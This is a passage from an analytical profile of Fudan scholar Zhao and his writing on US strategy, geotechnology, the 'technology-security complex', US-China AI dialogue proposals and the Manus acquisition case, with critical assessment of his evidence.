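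There are other candidates, because the biographies credit the delegations to CPIFA "and other institutions". Tsinghua's security centre has run a dialogue with Brookings on AI and international security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The centre also met the Carnegie Endowment online on 3 April 2025. Tsinghua University's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025) calls that meeting the "China-U.S. Track II Dialogue", although both of its themes concerned AI, which could explain how one event acquired two labels. However, Tsinghua would presumably have recognised its own dialogue and named it correctly.

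## Writing since 2018 on US strategy, technology and AI

### Where he publishes

Zhao writes mainly for Chinese journals that belong to state or party bodies. These five publications appear most often in Fudan University's list of his selected work, which runs from 2010 to 2022:

| Publication | Publisher | Pieces | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Studies* (美国研究) | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, with the Chinese Association for American Studies | 7 | 2011–2021 |
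| *Contemporary World* (当代世界) | The International Department's publishing house | 7 | 2010–2014 |
| *Contemporary International Relations* (现代国际关系) | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | 5 | 2013–2019 |
| *Outlook* (瞭望) | Xinhua news agency | 5 | 2013–2015 |
| *Chinese Social Sciences Today* (中国社会科学报) | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 4 | 2014–2017 |

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations come under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Chinese foreign policy scholars routinely publish in the institutes' journal, so Zhao's five articles there don't imply a tie to the ministry.

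His last listed piece in *Contemporary World* dates from June 2014, five years before he left the International Department, so the move to Fudan cannot explain why he stopped. *Outlook*, a news magazine, drops out of the list a year later. From 2018 he favoured research journals, publishing four of his seven *American Studies* articles and three more in the academy's *World Economics and Politics*. Chinese universities reward such articles when they hire and promote, which may have motivated him. But the list is a selection, and a professor choosing work for a university page would probably leave out recent magazine pieces.

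In English, he writes most regularly for China-US Focus, the website of the exchange foundation where he is a supervisor. The site published ten of his columns between January 2024 and October 2025, eight of them in 2024. He also contributes to *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper.

### His account of American strategy

At the end of 2017, Zhao was writing about "competition and cooperation" between China and the United States. That December, Donald Trump's first National Security Strategy described China as a challenger to American power, and Zhao's titles soon began to emphasise competition. In 2018 he wrote about a "strategic transformation" of the relationship. In 2019 he analysed Washington's "competitive" strategy for a Chinese audience and published "Chinese Perspectives on US-China Strategic Competition" in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, an English-language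 journal based at Tsinghua. Of the 21 articles and papers that Fudan lists for 2018 to 2022, 19 concern American policy or US–China relations.

He developed a broader theory in *The US Strategy to Maintain Hegemony and the Future of China-US Relations* (2023), which appeared in *China International Studies*, an English-language journal from the foreign ministry's think tank. He gives the argument at length in a Chinese article with almost the same title, *美国霸权护持战略的调适与中美关系的未来* (2023), which came out one issue earlier in *Foreign Affairs Review*. Scholars have argued for decades over whether American power is declining. Zhao thinks they have neglected "hegemonic renewal", in which a weakened leading state rebuilds the basis of its power. He thinks the United States is weaker relative to others than it was after the Cold War, but that rivals have often spurred it to act, and that China is now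 doing so.

Zhao divides that power into three kinds. Material power is economic and technological strength. America's share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, and federal research spending fell from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.7 percent. Joe Biden's government responded with an industrial strategy that included $52.7 billion in support for chips. Network power comes from alliances. Zhao describes a "composite" system in which Washington combines treaty allies with looser partners, links Europe to Asia, and forms small coalitions around single issues such as critical minerals. Ideational power is the appeal of American values. He thinks the decline of democracy at home has damaged that appeal, which Biden tried to restore partly by protecting voting rights.

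Much of the evidence for material renewal is money that governments and companies had promised. Zhao cites an industry estimate that more than 35 companies were investing nearly $200 billion in chip projects. That is good evidence that the subsidies attracted investors, but it can't show whether the new factories will compete with Asian ones. Zhao warns that American aims in different fields contradict one another, and his own material contains an example. Biden's tax credits for electric cars required a share of the battery minerals to come from the United States or its free-trade partners. The European Union had no free-trade agreement with the United States, although the strategy depended on its cooperation. Zhao advises China to respond with confidence, prudence and finesse.

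In a footnote to the Chinese version, he credits two state-funded projects that his biographies don't name. The National Social Science Fund funded one on globalisation and the "community with a shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's phrase for the world order he wants. The education ministry funded the other, on changes in American science and technology and American technological competition with China. Zhao doesn't say who led either project.

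Zhao is more confident about China in his newspaper writing from 2026. He wrote *New vision for stable, constructive ties* (2026) for *China Daily* the day after Xi and Trump met in Beijing on 14 May. The two leaders had agreed on a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which he takes to mean cooperation first, moderate competition, manageable differences and a promise of peace. He thinks Washington changed its position because pressure had failed, as China's economy withstood the tariffs and Beijing built up its own means of retaliation, including its hold over rare earths. He made much the same case in January in *Steering Sino-US relations in the right direction* (2026).

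By May he thought China had "gained the upper hand" in a contest over openness and certainty. Some of his figures support this less well than he suggests. He cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that industries using rare earths produce about 4 percent of American GDP, but the damage from a cut-off would depend on stockpiles and how long the cut-off lasted. China's trade surplus of nearly 1.2 trillion dollars in 2025 points to resilient exports, but it also means China relies on other countries to keep buying, and it gives them a reason to impose tariffs of their own.

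In 2012 Zhao worried that China would misjudge its own strength, but in 2026 he wrote that the Americans had misjudged it. He may have changed his mind, but the 2026 article appeared in a state newspaper the morning after a summit, where he would have had little room to express doubts. The 2023 article, which warned about American renewal, is probably a better guide to how he rates the United States. His late-2026 column for China-US Focus, "What Reshaping of U.S. Brand Means for China", is also more wary. According to a summary by Tsinghua's security centre, he sees American policy becoming more populist, nationalist, techno-nationalist and transactional, and wants China to adjust its strategy accordingly.

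### The Belt and Road book and the turn to technology

Zhao came to technology partly through the Belt and Road, on which he also planned a book. Fudan's biography credits him with *The Belt & Road Initiative and China's Connectivity-oriented Global Diplomacy*. The publication list on the same page includes what is clearly the same book, under a slightly different title, as "forthcoming" from The Commercial Press in Beijing. The list also includes articles from mid-2022, so the book was probably still unpublished then, although the "forthcoming" label could be older than those entries. Without a publisher's or library record, it is safer not to count the book among his published works.

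In 2018 Zhao wrote about American efforts to counterbalance the Belt and Road Initiative. In 2020 he published an article on how Washington viewed and responded to the Digital Silk Road, the part of the initiative that covers telecommunications networks, data centres and other digital projects. Later that year he wrote about the Trump administration's order that TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app's American business, which he treated as a case of strategic competition. He returned to the rivalry over the Belt and Road in 2021 in *China International Strategy Review*, a journal he had once edited.

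In a 2021 article in the Chinese journal *Pacific Journal* (太平洋学报), he called the American approach "integrated suppression" (统合性压制). The phrase suggests separate measures working together to hold China back, which is how he describes American policy in later work. He cited the article in 2023 to support the point that Biden's government put technology at the centre of its competition with China. A Renmin University series that reprints selected journal articles carried both this article and the one on the Digital Silk Road.

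Only three of the 21 pieces from 2018 to 2022 have a technology subject in their titles, so the larger shift came afterwards. In *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (2023), on American pressure against China's chip industry, he used the term "geotechnology" for the way technology and great-power rivalry affect each other. He borrowed from international relations theory the distinction between internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, and external balancing, in which it works through allies. He counts subsidies for American chip-making as internal balancing, and apparently export controls and investment screening as well. He counts as external balancing a "chip alliance" of overlapping groups that cooperate on research, supply chains and the protection of technology.

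He also described how rivalries within the American chip industry, disputes between chip companies and the US government, and differences with allies held the policy back. In *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens* (2024), he presented geotechnology to English-language readers as a successor to geopolitics and geo-economics. He expected Washington to widen its lead as far as it could and perhaps to try to reverse some of China's advances.

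### The "technology-security complex"

Zhao's best-known idea about technology is probably the "technology-security complex". He introduced it to Chinese scholars in *The Technology-Security Complex and US Strategy Toward China* (2024) and to English readers in the column *Dealing with the New Technology-Security Complex* (13 January 2025). He uses the term for the growing ties between American national security agencies and the technology world, including companies, investors, industry associations and think tanks. The agencies get help with weapons, intelligence and strategy, while the companies, as he wrote in *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (2025), get money and political influence.

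He compares it to the military-industrial complex, the Cold War alliance between the Pentagon and arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics. The newer companies, Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, have venture capital backing, and the government partners now include the State Department and the agencies that fund basic science. Zhao hasn't settled how new this is. He calls the complex a "variant" of the old one and, in the January column, "truly a different entity". By 2026 he was writing about the "renewal" of the military-industrial complex.

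Most of his evidence is about people. Jason Matheny worked on technology at the National Security Council before heading the think tank RAND. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. Jacob Helberg, who came from Silicon Valley, founded the Hill and Valley Forum to bring lawmakers and technology executives together, and called it a coalition to win "the second cold war with China". Trump then chose him for a senior economic post at the State Department. Zhao also cites institutions such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the hundreds of bills on China that members of Congress have proposed.

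In *Technology Hawks, National Security and the U.S. Strategic Competition against China* (2025), Zhao defines "technology hawks" as members of the business, political and academic elites who want the United States to defend its lead, speed up decoupling and curb China's technological development. He adds them to the older categories of "economic hawks" and "ideological hawks", and expects the technology hawks to gain influence in Trump's second term.

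The examples show that officials and technology executives know one another and move between government and industry. They are weaker evidence that the companies are driving policy, because a government that already feared China would also recruit experts and buy from Palantir. The idea fits military suppliers better than it fits Nvidia. Zhao mentions Nvidia's frequent contact with the National Security Council, but those talks concerned export controls that stop the company from selling its best chips to China. His 2023 article listed conflicts between the government and chip companies as a limit on American policy. Zhao also doesn't compare the US with China, where Beijing has promoted "military-civil fusion", its programme for sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. An American hawk would cite that programme as a reason for the ties Zhao criticises.

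Biden pointed to the same trend two days after the January column, when he warned of a "tech-industrial complex" in his farewell address. However, he was worried about the power of rich technology companies over Americans, not about China.

Zhao has since extended the argument to people who move between the two countries. In *大国竞争下美国科技人才政策的重塑及其影响*, a study of US policy on scientific talent, Zhao and Chen Yutong (2026) found that the United States was tightening visas and limiting joint research while training more scientists at home. They expect scientific relations to settle into "openness with boundaries", and they want China to stay open while training more of its own experts. Chen was a master's student at Fudan, so this is probably the paper on scientific ties that the South China Morning Post covered. The Xi Jinping Economic Thought Research Center funded the work.

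### The Shanghai Forum proposal on AI

Zhao made his most direct proposal on artificial intelligence at the Shanghai Forum, a conference that Fudan hosts. The public source is a three-paragraph English summary on a Fudan website, dated 6 May 2026. It refers to "a potential 'Trump 2.0' administration" more than a year after Trump returned to office, so the exact wording may partly come from a translator or an older draft.

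Zhao writes that the United States has moved from governing AI's risks to accelerating innovation, and that it promotes a complete set of American AI products, from chips to applications, among its allies. China, he writes, puts more weight on practical uses in manufacturing and infrastructure, on AI-equipped robots and other machines, and on open-source models. He divides AI activity into basic research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses, and recommends "gradual, pragmatic, and modular" dialogue. "Modular" presumably means that talks in one area could continue if those in another stalled. He asks both governments to consider resuming official AI talks and to coordinate more closely on biosecurity and on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. He also wants them to provide more AI-related public goods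 for developing countries.

The sorting would let scientists and companies go ahead with their own discussions even if military uses are too sensitive to discuss in detail. But a general-purpose model can be a research project, a commercial product and a military tool at once. Zhao himself describes such overlap in his writing on the technology-security complex, in which the Pentagon buys AI from commercial companies and security officials review basic research. He doesn't explain who would decide where a given system belongs, or whether chip export controls would be open for discussion.

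His choice of topics differs from what a comparison of Chinese and American documents would suggest. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues coded 430 passages from 44 policy and company documents by the risk or type of governance each addressed. They found strong agreement on making systems reliable, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested parties. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was only moderate overall. It was closer on chemical and biological weapons, but the Chinese evidence there was thin. One draft safety standard mentioned AI's use in making such weapons, and a later draft dropped the reference.

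Zhao's proposal thus starts with the subjects where failure would be most serious, while Siddiqui and colleagues found the easiest common ground in more ordinary ones. That isn't a strong objection to his proposal, since governments may discuss a danger because they disagree about it. The study is also out of date on the American side, because its documents date from April 2024 or earlier and many of the American passages come from a Biden executive order that Trump later revoked.

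Xi and Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Zhao asks for deeper coordination but gives no next step. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's security centre, is more specific in the centre's June 2026 report. He proposes dividing nuclear systems into stages of deployment and decision, identifying the risks at each, and inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Zhao offers no comparable detail on biosecurity, such as which models need testing or what the two sides would tell each other about the results.

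Eight days after the date on Zhao's summary, Xi and Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The timing doesn't show that he influenced them, since other Chinese experts were also calling for talks and officials would have prepared the agreement well before the summit. Zhao didn't mention the agreement in his *China Daily* column the next day, which includes technology only as one of several areas of deep disagreement. The agreement didn't settle much, and in a *Foreign Policy* article republished in early September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, was still urging both governments to move quickly and give the talks clear goals.

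### Manus and loss of control

Zhao also wrote about Manus, an AI company that China stopped the US company Meta from buying. Yan (2026) gives the history in *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*. Manus launched an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, in March 2025. That July its parent company, which had operated from Beijing and Wuhan, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China from 120 to 40. In December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, and the authorities later barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission blocked the sale.

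The subtitle of Zhao's article "The US Steps Up Its AI Competition with China" refers to complex lessons from Manus. The Tsinghua centre's website shows the title as a link beside Xiao (2026), *Beyond the AI Race Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty*. The title emphasises American competition, although a Chinese commission blocked the deal. The title alone is not enough to attribute an argument to Zhao. The same commission has funded some of his research, but there is no indication that it funded this article.

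His known work includes nothing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or on humans losing control of advanced systems. The titles on Fudan's list, his later technology articles and the Shanghai Forum summary all treat AI mainly as a matter between states. Fudan's list ends in 2022 and his policy reports are internal, so he may have written about either subject elsewhere. Some of his colleagues at the Tsinghua centre have done so publicly. Sun counts loss of control among the risks that China and the United States share, and Xiao lists it among the subjects that Chinese and American experts already discuss in unofficial dialogues.
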